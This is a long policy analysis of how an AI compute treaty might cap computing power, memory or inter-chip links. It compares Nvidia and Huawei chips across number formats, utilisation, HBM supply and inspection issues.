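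To comply with the caps, American owners would have to give up nearly two-thirds of the computing power they had at the end of 2025, and a larger share of what they have now. China would have to give up about a third of its link speed. The United States therefore faces the larger immediate cut, but it would end up with far more computing power if both countries then rebuilt their fleets with B300s and 950DTs.

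American owners' present plans also take them further past the caps. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

Chinese plans show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek wants to install at one site in Inner Mongolia would use 16% of the national link cap but only 3% of the computing cap. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM. In FP4 that is roughly 4 million PFLOP/s. Added to China's 7 million, it would take the country past the computing cap that year, even if China added nothing in 2027. Large H200 imports would take it past the cap sooner.

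This forecast assumes that no treaty is in force. If China obeyed the link cap, a fleet of 950DTs could not exceed 2 million PFLOP/s, so it would never reach the computing cap. The newer 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT but only slightly faster links. A fleet of 960DTs would therefore also reach the link cap first, at 909,000 chips and 3.6 million PFLOP/s.

### Mistakes that change the answer

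A shortage and a cap are different limits, but they are easy to confuse because analysts use the same word for both. Epoch AI, for example, calls the supply of HBM "the binding constraint" on Huawei's production. That shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make each year, while the treaty cap in the example limits how much memory the country's whole fleet has. As the figures above show, China can be short of HBM and over a memory cap at the same time, because it bought and stockpiled so much before the shortage.

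Chip supply can be added to the formula as one more term. If a country started with no chips and could get only the 240,000 950DTs that Chinese-made HBM would supply in 2026, that number would be the smallest term, and no treaty cap would bind. Raising the caps would not help that year, but more HBM would help a great deal. After four years of output at the same rate, the fleet would have 960,000 chips and the link cap would be close to binding. Once it did bind, more HBM would not help unless the link cap also rose.

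Mixing number formats causes a different kind of error. Comparing the B300's 13.5 PFLOP/s in FP4 with the 950DT's 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 makes the American chip look 13.5 times as fast. The ratio is 6.75 when both chips are rated in FP4 and 4.5 when both are rated in FP8. The ratio between the fleets also depends on the format. Under the illustrative caps, the largest American fleet has five times the computing power of the largest Chinese one in FP4, but only 3.3 times in FP8. The earlier estimate that the American fleet is 8 to 13 times as large as the Chinese one rests mainly on FP8 ratings, so 3.3 is the comparable figure.

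A compute cap is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify a number format. If the limit of 10 million PFLOP/s applied to FP8, it would permit 2.2 million B300s. The American fleet would then reach the memory cap first, at 1.04 million chips, so the United States would bargain over that cap instead.

Official totals can also be ambiguous about number format. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025, but the comment doesn't give the format. That total would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if measured in FP16, close to the 1.8 million estimated from chip counts, but only half as many if measured in FP8.

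As with Rubin, Nvidia gives the B300 a second, higher FP4 rating that assumes ideal data, 144 PFLOP/s for the board of eight. At that rating, 556,000 chips would reach the cap instead of 741,000. Huawei's figures for the 950DT don't include a similar increase, so a fair comparison uses the B300's lower rating of 108 PFLOP/s per board.

How inspectors count link speed also matters. If a treaty set the link cap at 1 million TB/s and inspectors used the two-way speeds that both companies advertise, the cap would permit only 556,000 B300s on the American side and 500,000 950DTs on the Chinese side. Both sides would then reach the link cap first, which would limit the American fleet to 7.5 million PFLOP/s and the Chinese fleet to 1 million.

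## Set the cap on computing power

A fleet of new Nvidia chips reaches this cap before the other caps because each chip has so much computing power relative to its memory and links. How much American owners would lose depends on which number format the cap uses. Suppose a treaty set the illustrative limit of 10 million PFLOP/s without specifying the format. The 14 million H100-equivalents that American companies owned at the end of 2025 can do roughly 14 million PFLOP/s in FP16 and 28 million in FP8. Their owners would have to give up 29% of their computing power if the limit were read as FP16 and 64% if it were read as FP8. China's 3 million H100-equivalents would be under the limit in either format.

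### Number formats

The cap's number format matters because new chips don't double their speed each time the numbers become half as long. Negotiators therefore can't pick any format and scale the cap to fit. The B300 does 2.25 PFLOP/s in FP16, twice that in FP8, and six times its FP16 speed in FP4. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for FP8 and FP4 only, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the first Blackwell chips in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times as fast in FP16, where it does about 4 PFLOP/s.

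Huawei is moving in the same direction. In the September roadmap published by Tom's Hardware, the Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, is planned to deliver 2 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The FP4 figure is double what Huawei announced a year earlier. The 970 and 980 are also planned to be roughly four times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Lockwood's reference notes, which quote Huawei's technical white paper, list the fastest version of the current chip, the 950DT, at 0.547 PFLOP/s in FP16, 1.034 in FP8 and 2.007 in FP4.

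The table divides Nvidia's ratings by Huawei's. The roadmap gives no FP16 rate for the 960s, so the table assumes it is half the FP8 rate, which is roughly the ratio on the 950.

| Nvidia chip ÷ Huawei chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 ÷ Ascend 950DT | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Rubin ÷ Ascend 950DT | 7.3 | 17 | 17 |
| Rubin ÷ Ascend 960DT | ~4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Rubin ÷ Ascend 960PR | ~4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

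Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to reach about 17.5-fold next year, the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 to the 950's 2 PFLOP/s. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, and the gap between Rubin and that chip is half as large. Against the 960PR, the gap halves again in FP4 but not in FP8.

The format matters even more for a whole year's production. Suppose Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 are three-quarters B300s and one-quarter Rubins, and that Huawei's 910Cs, which lack the shorter floating-point formats, do all their work at FP16 speed. Nvidia's chips would then have about 18 times the total computing power of Huawei's in FP16, 33 times in FP8 and 48 times in FP4.

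A cap in one format also leaves computing power in the others uncapped. For each PFLOP/s of FP16, a B300 has 6 PFLOP/s of FP4, a Rubin almost 9, and a 950DT only 3.7. Under equal FP16 caps, an American fleet of Rubins could therefore do 2.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic as a Chinese fleet of 950DTs. Under equal FP4 caps, the Chinese fleet could do 2.4 times as much FP16 arithmetic as the American one, but it would need 17 times as many chips to reach the cap.

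No single number format covers both training and inference. Reflection AI, which develops open models, trained its latest one mostly in BF16, a variant of FP16, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but supplies it to users in FP8 and FP4. DeepSeek trains in FP8. An FP16 or FP8 cap therefore comes closer to limiting training, and an FP4 cap to limiting inference.

Total Processing Performance, the measure in the MIRI drafts, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, but the result still depends on which number format is chosen. A B300 scores 36,000 in FP16 or FP8 and 54,000 in FP4. A Rubin scores about 64,000 in FP16 and 140,000 in FP8 or FP4. The 950DT scores between 8,000 and 8,800 in all three. A rule that used each chip's highest score would at least stop makers from moving their gains into a format the cap doesn't count. Negotiators could get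 a similar result with two ceilings, one in FP16 and one in FP4.

They would also have to define which number types count as each format. Nvidia and Huawei use different kinds of 4-bit number, and Huawei has its own 8-bit format, HiF8, which it claims is almost as precise as FP16 and as fast as FP8. A treaty that listed formats by name would not cover new ones. Defining them by length would cover HiF8, but if Huawei's claim is right, the 950 could use its 8-bit allowance for work that would otherwise need FP16.

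### Converting a chip that has no FP8

Most published totals avoid the format question by using H100-equivalents. Epoch AI rates the 910C by its FP16 speed and the other chips by their FP8 speed, so the 910C's score, from speeds in trillions of operations per second, is:

780 ÷ 989 = 0.79 H100-equivalents

The published figure is fair for work in FP16. For a model in FP8, the 910C must still compute in FP16, at 780 trillion operations per second, while the H100 speeds up to 1,979 trillion. The 910C then runs at 0.39 times the speed of the H100, half the published figure.

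The 910C does have an 8-bit integer mode, INT8. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek has converted its models to INT8 to run them on 910Cs. If INT8 is twice as fast as FP16 on the 910C, as it nearly is on the 950, the 0.79 figure holds for inference with converted models. It still overstates the chip's performance for training in FP8.

The error also distorts comparisons between Huawei's own chips. The published conversion counts a 910C as 0.79 and a 950DT as about 0.51, so replacing a 910C with a 950DT would free about a third of the 910C's allowance. But the 950DT is a third faster in FP8 and has more memory bandwidth. If a treaty used this conversion, China could replace 910Cs with 950DTs and raise its real FP8 speed while its official total fell.

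Counting each 910C as 0.39 of an H100 would lower the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 710,000. It would also lower the estimate for China at the end of that year, now 3 million, by roughly 0.4 million.

Among American chips, the H100 has no FP4 mode, so other chips' FP4 speeds have to be compared with its FP8 speed. On that basis, a B300 rises from 2.3 H100-equivalents in FP8 to 6.8 in FP4, and a Rubin rises from 8.8 to nearly 18. In FP16, a Rubin equals only 4 H100s. Conversions to the H100, a 2022 chip, will get worse as chipmakers add formats it lacks, so a treaty would do better to state its cap in PFLOP/s and name the format.

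Inspectors would also need to know which version of a chip they were looking at. Huawei sells the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of its main computing cores. The company's keynote gave the chip's FP4 speed as 2 PFLOP/s, but it works out at 1.78 per chip in Huawei's large Atlas 950 system and 1.56 in one of its smaller servers. Counting every 950DT at the keynote figure would overstate the slowest version's computing power by almost 30%.

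### Peak speed or achieved speed

These ratings are peaks, the speeds chips would reach if their arithmetic units never waited for data. Real work uses a fraction of that. Epoch AI thinks the fraction is lower on Huawei's chips because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. If so, a cap on peak speed would count computing power that China's developers can't yet use.

The best available comparison is between two models of nearly the same size, both mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Reflection AI trained its model, with 501 billion weights, on 6,144 B300s. In steady running the chips achieved 21% of their FP16 peak, or 0.47 PFLOP/s each. Including the slow periods after restarts, the average was 18%. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) reports 19.1% of peak, or 0.135 PFLOP/s per chip, for a model of 505 billion weights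 on 384 of Huawei's 910Cs. That percentage is based on a lower peak rating than the usual 0.78 PFLOP/s. With the usual rating, it would be about 17%.

The B300's peak FP16 rating is 2.9 times the 910C's, but it was 3.5 times as fast in these two runs, so the Huawei chips did about a fifth worse than the ratings suggest. The true difference may be larger. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, measured 21 training steps on a small cluster, while Reflection AI completed a full run on 16 times as many chips, and utilisation usually falls as clusters grow. But *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report on Huawei's own model, claims 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which is higher than Reflection AI achieved on Nvidia's.

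Evidence about inference is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* gives a figure about a quarter below the 79% that the chips' FP16 ratings imply. The 910C's memory is almost as fast as the H100's, so slow memory doesn't explain much of the shortfall. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. That four-to-one ratio is close to the ratio between the B300's and 950DT's FP16 and FP8 ratings, with no extra discount for software. The claim comes from a leaked transcript, and Liang may have been comparing only ratings.

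These utilisation figures all come from training runs that succeeded, so they make the hardware look better than it is. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The training measurements also don't cover the Ascend 950, whose new architecture requires much of its software to be rewritten.

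American owners could also object to peak ratings. Reflection AI's chips used 21% of their FP16 peak but only 3.5% of the 13.5 PFLOP/s that Nvidia advertises for FP4. An FP4 cap would count FP4 arithmetic against the company even though its training run didn't use any.

Negotiators could give China a discount, for example by counting each Ascend PFLOP/s as 0.8. But better software alone can raise utilisation quickly after the signing. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write training software for particular models and chips, and compared it with the standard packages. The first two rows of the table come from *Pangu Ultra MoE* and from Sun and colleagues, and the others from *ForgeTrain*.

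| Model and chips | Share of peak before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 4,000 then 6,000 Ascends | 18.9% | 30.0% | 59% |
| 7 billion weights, 64 Ascend 910Cs | 35.7% | 48.0% | 35% |
| 130 million weights, 2 Ascend 910s | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33% |
| 1 billion weights, 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| 1 billion weights, 2 H100s | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 billion weights (mixture of experts), H100s | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |

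On the model with 1 billion weights, the new software cut Huawei's disadvantage from 8 percentage points to 4. A discount of a fifth could disappear after one or two improvements of this size, and China would keep the larger allowance. The smallest tests show the most about software and the least about large clusters, where communication causes much of the waste. (The 50% utilisation that the MIRI drafters assumed for 16 H100s, and that If Anyone Builds It calls "realistic but optimistic", fits the small tests better than the large ones.)

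A treaty could instead cap the speed that chips achieve in use, but inspectors would struggle to measure it because it depends on what the owner is running. Reflection AI's chips reached 21% in the main training run, 13.7% in a later stage with longer texts, and 7.7% when the texts were longer still. The range is wider in inference. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another. An owner could run inefficient work on inspection day to stay under the cap, and an honest owner could break it by installing a software update.

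Peak ratings are therefore the better basis for a cap, though they are somewhat unfair to China. The unfairness is small compared with the effect of the number format. Software slows Huawei's chips by perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their rated speed relative to Nvidia's, while moving from FP16 to FP4 multiplies the ratio between the two companies' 2026 output by more than two and a half.

### A national total or a limit on each chip

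A cap on a country's total computing power leaves owners free to choose their chips. Under a limit of 10 million PFLOP/s in FP8, a country could have 571,000 Rubins, 2.2 million B300s or 9.7 million 950DTs. Huawei is expected to make about 1.1 million 950s of both types in 2026, so at that rate China would need about nine years to reach the limit with 950s alone.

The alternative is a cap on each chip's speed. A cap at the B300's FP8 speed of 4.5 PFLOP/s would ban Nvidia's Rubin but allow every Ascend until the 980, which Huawei plans for 2029 at 7.2 PFLOP/s. A cap at the B300's FP4 speed of 13.5 PFLOP/s would constrain only Nvidia until 2028, when Huawei plans to release the 970 at 14 PFLOP/s. Even a cap at the H100's FP8 speed would allow the 950s, although the 960DT, at 2 PFLOP/s, would exceed it by about 1%.

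A per-chip ceiling doesn't limit total computing power, because an owner can buy more of the slower chips. Huawei's large systems already make up for weak chips this way. The Next Platform's opinion piece *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* argues that American export controls won't hold China back, because Chinese engineers used many weaker devices to build exascale supercomputers before the United States did.

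American companies could respond in the same way. Replacing one Rubin in FP8 would take four B300s, which together have four times the memory and twice the link speed, and draw about twice the power or more. A per-chip ceiling would therefore slow the growth of American computing mostly by making it more expensive, unless other caps also applied. Under a memory cap, for example, the American fleet would reach its limit much sooner.

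The ceiling would also need a definition of a chip. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting its 144 compute dies, and later renamed it the NVL72, counting the 72 packages that each hold two dies. If a treaty counted each die as a chip, Rubin's rating would halve, and a maker could keep adding dies to a package without breaking the rule. Rubin also computes faster at higher power limits, which owners can set in software up to 2,300 W. Inspectors would have to rate it at the highest limit, because an owner could declare a lower one and raise it after they left.

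## Set the cap on memory

A memory cap could take years to constrain China, even though China is short of HBM, because the cap applies to its whole fleet and the shortage limits only what it adds each year. Suppose a treaty allowed each country 1 billion GB, counting the memory on every accelerator. China will have at least 420 million GB at the end of 2026, of which only 23 million is the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects in this year's 950DTs. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese-made HBM will supply about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which is roughly 1 million Ascend 960DTs, or 280 million GB. Even if Huawei reached that rate a year early and kept making 950PRs as fast as it does now, China would end 2027 with about 800 million GB, so raising the cap to 2 billion GB would not let it add any more chips before then.

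American owners already had about 1.1 billion GB at the end of 2025, so they would have to give up chips on the day the cap took effect.

China would reach the cap later, and the cap would then limit it to much less computing power. Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's 960DT both have 288 GB of memory, so a cap of 1 billion GB would allow about 3.5 million of either chip. That many Rubins could do 122 million PFLOP/s in FP4, and that many 960DTs could do 14 million, a ratio of almost 9 to 1. The ratio is the same in FP8. The American fleet now has 8 to 13 times the computing power of the Chinese fleet, so the ratio under the cap would be near the low end of that range. But the gap is growing, because Nvidia's output in 2026 was 26 times Huawei's. An equal memory cap would stop that growth, but China could no longer narrow the gap by building more 960DTs.

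### What China can obtain

Most of the HBM in China's present chips is foreign. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced its controls, and 31 December, when it required full compliance. China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and 11.4 million of them came from Samsung. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that it would last through 2026.

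The supply that replaces the stockpile depends mainly on the memory maker CXMT. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecasts 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI bases its forecast on these wafer numbers, so the two forecasts are not independent.

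Much of the memory made from those wafers is unusable. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's memory dies pass inspection and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so about 25% of the dies end up in working stacks. Stacked dies can crack, warp and overheat, and taller stacks are harder still to make. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites Reuters' sources who put the yield of CXMT's newer HBM3E at a similar 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, the same wafers would supply nearly three times as much HBM.

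CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary memory currently earns higher margins than its HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer, and its listing prospectus discloses no HBM project. Wang and colleagues therefore build government pressure into their forecast for later years. Patel and colleagues estimated that less than half of CXMT's wafers could supply tens of millions of stacks once it had converted its production lines. China's HBM supply is therefore limited partly by a decision about what CXMT should make, and Beijing could change that limit faster than past output would suggest.

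Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ. Patel and colleagues forecast 2 million CXMT stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which take eight stacks each. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM implies just under 1 million stacks, at four each, but this is only Huawei's share. Press reports are more pessimistic. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites an industry source who thought CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce HBM3 before 2027. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. It also reported that nobody had confirmed any output from XMC's line of 3,000 wafers a month, under construction since early 2024. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

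If the press reports are right, most of those 240,000 chips either don't exist or contain someone else's memory. Without any of them, Huawei's estimated output for the year would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14%. Some 950DTs certainly exist. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a Taiwanese news report, says Huawei's cloud service had them in August and some recent buyers must wait until the second half of 2027. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the 950DT's memory.

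Smuggling may supply more of China's HBM than Epoch AI assumed. According to a report in The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, and some of it enters China through Hong Kong inside decoy processors. Wang and colleagues describe a similar route, in which firms in third countries ship partly assembled modules that don't legally count as finished AI chips, and Chinese companies recover the memory. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that one such trade, through the distributors CoAsia and Faraday, had stopped after they exposed it. But Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on renewed jumps in the two companies' revenue.

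TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays reports that grey-market HBM in China costs several times what HBM costs elsewhere, and that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months. Huawei apparently expects to still need foreign memory next year, as it has reportedly told some customers that a considerable share of the 960DT's HBM will come from Samsung and SK Hynix (unwire.hk, *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300*, 2026).

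### Two gaps that move in opposite directions

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company gets, after manufacturing losses, and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios gives the gap in total output. The figures below assume Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. They leave out the stockpile, smuggled stacks and the 950PR, so their gap for 2026 is far larger than the 26 to 1 between the companies' full output.

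| Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | ~200 | ~100 |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The HBM gap narrows because CXMT and XMC expand and waste less, while Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% to 44% by Epoch AI's estimate. The gap in computing power per GB grows because Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, its next flagship, while Huawei moves only to the 960. On these estimates, Huawei's main problem in 2026 is getting memory, but by 2028 its weaker processors matter almost as much.

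If both countries filled an equal cap on memory capacity, the first row would become 1 and the second row would not change. In 2028, Nvidia's chips would still have nine times the computing power and 2.9 times the bandwidth of China's per gigabyte of memory, so China would be less far behind in decode than in training or prefill.

The published figure of 9 is an average over all the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make, and it depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Epoch AI assumed that Rubin Ultra would have 256 GB of memory and run at 38 PFLOP/s in FP4, which would give it nearly 11 times the 960DT's computing power per GB. Nvidia originally announced 1 TB. With that much memory, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 5 across Epoch AI's range for the chip's speed, which is one to two times Rubin's. With 192 GB and 38 PFLOP/s, it would be 14. Nvidia's choice of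 memory size could therefore change the effect of an equal cap more than anything Huawei is likely to do by 2028.

### How builders respond to scarcity

Nvidia is considering giving Rubin Ultra less memory because it may not be able to buy enough. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions with 192 or 256 GB, both below the ordinary Rubin's 288 GB. Some have fewer than the 16 stacks Nvidia announced, and some use the older HBM4 in place of HBM4E. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026), in the trade publication DIGITIMES, has since reported a move from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of eight.

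A shorter stack of memory dies holds less data but has as many wires to the processor, so it can transfer data as fast as a taller one. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 GB, and both versions have 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses four stacks of eight dies, which CXMT can make more easily, and the larger uses four stacks of 12. When memory dies are scarce, using shorter stacks therefore gives more total bandwidth.

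Huawei instead gave up bandwidth by choosing slower memory for the 950PR. Epoch AI's evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The memory could also be a custom design that CXMT made for Huawei.

The decision raised output more than analysts had expected. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, and had forecast that Chinese memory would be enough for at most 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 990,000 Ascends with memory that Chinese firms could have supplied. Three-quarters of these are 950PRs, which are meant for prefill.

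A treaty cap would deliberately create the same kind of scarcity, and owners would probably respond in the same ways. If the treaty capped gigabytes, American companies could buy the Rubin Ultras with the least memory, which would have 192 GB and 38 PFLOP/s, or 63% more computing power per GB than Rubin. However, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) points out that developers may need more chips for a large model. Ten terabytes of weights and caches would fit on 10 chips with 1 TB each but would need 53 chips with 192 GB.

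China could also choose chips with less memory for their computing power. Under a cap on memory capacity, 950DTs with 96 GB would give it 50% more computing power than the 144 GB version for the same total memory, using the same processor. The 960PR, due in 2027, has 192 GB and 8 PFLOP/s in FP4, three times the 960DT's computing power per GB. Going much further would require more processor silicon per gigabyte, and Epoch AI warns that the bottleneck could then shift from memory to the output of SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips.

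### Stacks, gigabytes or terabytes per second

A treaty could cap the number of HBM stacks, total memory capacity or total memory bandwidth. The table compares an American fleet of Rubins with a Chinese fleet of 96 GB 950DTs when both are at the same cap. It uses Nvidia's revised bandwidth figure for Rubin, 19.2 TB/s.

| What the cap counts | American computing power ÷ Chinese (FP4) | American memory bandwidth ÷ Chinese |
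|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Capacity, GB | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Bandwidth, TB/s | 3.6 | 1 |

A cap that counts stacks is worst for China. Stacks are easy to count, since inspectors in an HBM factory could record each one as it left. But each of a Rubin's eight stacks holds 36 GB and delivers 2.4 TB/s, while each of a 910C's holds 16 GB and delivers 0.4 TB/s. China's stockpile of 13 million old stacks would use as much of the allowance as 1.6 million Rubins, which would have more than twice the memory and six times the bandwidth.

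A stack cap would also give builders a reason to make each stack taller and faster, whereas scarcity now encourages the opposite. Nvidia's suppliers plan stacks of 20 dies, and Nvidia is developing custom base dies (the bottom layer, which connects the stack to the processor). Unwire.hk reports that Huawei is working on a connection twice as wide as HBM4's, with five layers bonded directly together instead of linked by vertical wires as in ordinary HBM. Only the title of a paper on a draft conference programme is public so far, so outsiders don't know whether Huawei can manufacture it.

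A capacity cap hurts China less than a stack cap only if Huawei uses short stacks. With the 144 GB 950DT or the 960DT, the American advantage in computing power rises from 5.8 to 8.8. Among American buyers, a capacity cap would penalise AMD's customers, because AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory and Rubin has 288 GB. A cap of a billion gigabytes would permit 2.3 million MI455Xs or 3.5 million Rubins. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives the MI455X's bandwidth as 23.3 TB/s, at which the MI455Xs would have about a fifth less total bandwidth than the Rubins.

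A bandwidth cap is the best of the three for China, since Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in bandwidth than in anything else in the table. If China used 960DTs instead of 950DTs, the American advantage would be a factor of 4.4. If China filled the allowance with 960PRs, which have only 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, it could have 1.8 times the FP4 computing power of the American Rubins, though about 9% less in FP8. American owners couldn't do the same with Nvidia's existing low-bandwidth card, the RTX Pro 6000, because it has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR, and therefore less FP4 computing power per TB/s than Rubin.

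Bandwidth is also the hardest of the three to rate. Nvidia cut Rubin's listed figure from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in September without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Some Nvidia pages still list 22, and the totals for its eight-chip board work out to only 16.25 TB/s per chip. A cap of 10 million TB/s would permit 455,000 Rubins at the highest figure and 615,000 at the lowest. Capacity varies less, from 288 GB per chip in the large racks to about 250 GB on the board.

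Whatever the unit, the treaty would need to say which memory it covers. TrendForce notes that Huawei describes the memory in both 950s as its own HBM, and Tom's Hardware also lists the 950PR's memory as HBM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR's memory resembles ordinary LPDDR, a technical definition based on stacked dies and wide connections could exclude it. The 750,000 950PRs expected this year hold 96 million GB, nearly a quarter of the estimate for China's whole fleet. Excluding that memory would leave China room under the cap for more HBM chips. Counting all memory attached to an accelerator would prevent this, and inspectors would not have to argue over each new kind of memory.

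### Decode and training

A memory cap would affect decode most directly. If a chip's memory is full of model weights and users' caches, and the chip must read all of it to generate one more token for each user, then each user's generation speed is the chip's memory bandwidth divided by its capacity. That is 12.5 tokens per second on the 950PR, about 28 on the B300 and the 144 GB 950DT, 33 on the 960DT and 67 on Rubin. Actual speeds are higher, but the ranking is a fair guide to which chips suit decode.

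Memory capacity limits how many users can share each reading of the weights. If the model fills 100 GB, as in the earlier example, and each user's cache takes 1 GB, a 950DT with 144 GB can serve 44 users and a 960DT with 288 GB can serve 188. The 950DT then generates about 1,200 tokens per second in total, and the 960DT about 6,300. The 960DT has 2.4 times the bandwidth but generates about five times as many tokens, because each reading of the weights serves more users.

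If a cap covered only memory bandwidth or only capacity, owners could therefore still increase decode throughput by adding more of the other. They could add capacity under a bandwidth cap and serve more users with each read of the model's weights, or buy faster memory under a capacity cap. Operators can also spread one copy of a model over many chips, which frees memory for caches but requires fast links between the chips.

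Measured performance is consistent with this. One 950DT reaches 30–40% of an Nvidia B200's inference performance, according to published DeepSeek figures reported by 聯合新聞網. The 950DT has about 22% of the B200's FP4 speed and half its memory bandwidth, so the result lies between the two ratios, as expected for a service that does both prefill and decode. DeepSeek got this result with software it had tuned for Ascend chips, and other developers may do worse.

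A memory cap would affect training much less. Reflection AI's 6,144 B300s had 1.8 million GB of memory in total, less than 0.2% of a national allowance of 1 billion GB, and this was far more than the model needed. Its 501 billion weights fill about 1 TB in a 16-bit format, and the extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight take perhaps several times as much. Developers can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, though this takes more arithmetic. A national memory cap would limit how many such runs a country could carry out at once, but would hardly constrain any single run.

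Reinforcement learning is an exception. A developer has the model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely, so much of the work is decode. This is one reason Patel and colleagues thought slow memory was unsuitable for training leading models. A cap on total bandwidth would slow this stage more than a cap on gigabytes would if owners switched to chips with shorter, faster stacks.

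## Set the cap on links between chips

A cap on links between chips would limit China under some definitions, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. But a cap on the speed of each chip's links would constrain Nvidia's Rubin and not Huawei's current chips. A cap on the number of chips in a domain would break up Google's systems as well as Huawei's.

### Two ways to build a scale-up domain

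Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its rack with copper cables, and the rack's switches can carry traffic from all of them at full speed at once. This kind of network, called non-blocking, lets software place a piece of work on any chip in the rack without slowing the work down. A B300's connection is nine times slower outside the rack, so Nvidia relies on software to keep heavy traffic inside. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announces a rack of the same size, called Helios, with 72 MI455X chips.

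In 2022 Nvidia announced a larger domain, a system of 256 H100s, but dropped it because the optical parts and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Its next attempt, with 576 Rubin Ultras, is due in 2028 and uses copper inside each rack and optics between racks.

Huawei accepted the drawbacks that deterred Nvidia. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 12 racks of 910Cs and four of switches. It needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues say it has no copper links, while Epoch AI says that Huawei uses copper inside the racks. Each chip's links are less than half as fast as the B300's, but the network is non-blocking across all 384 chips.

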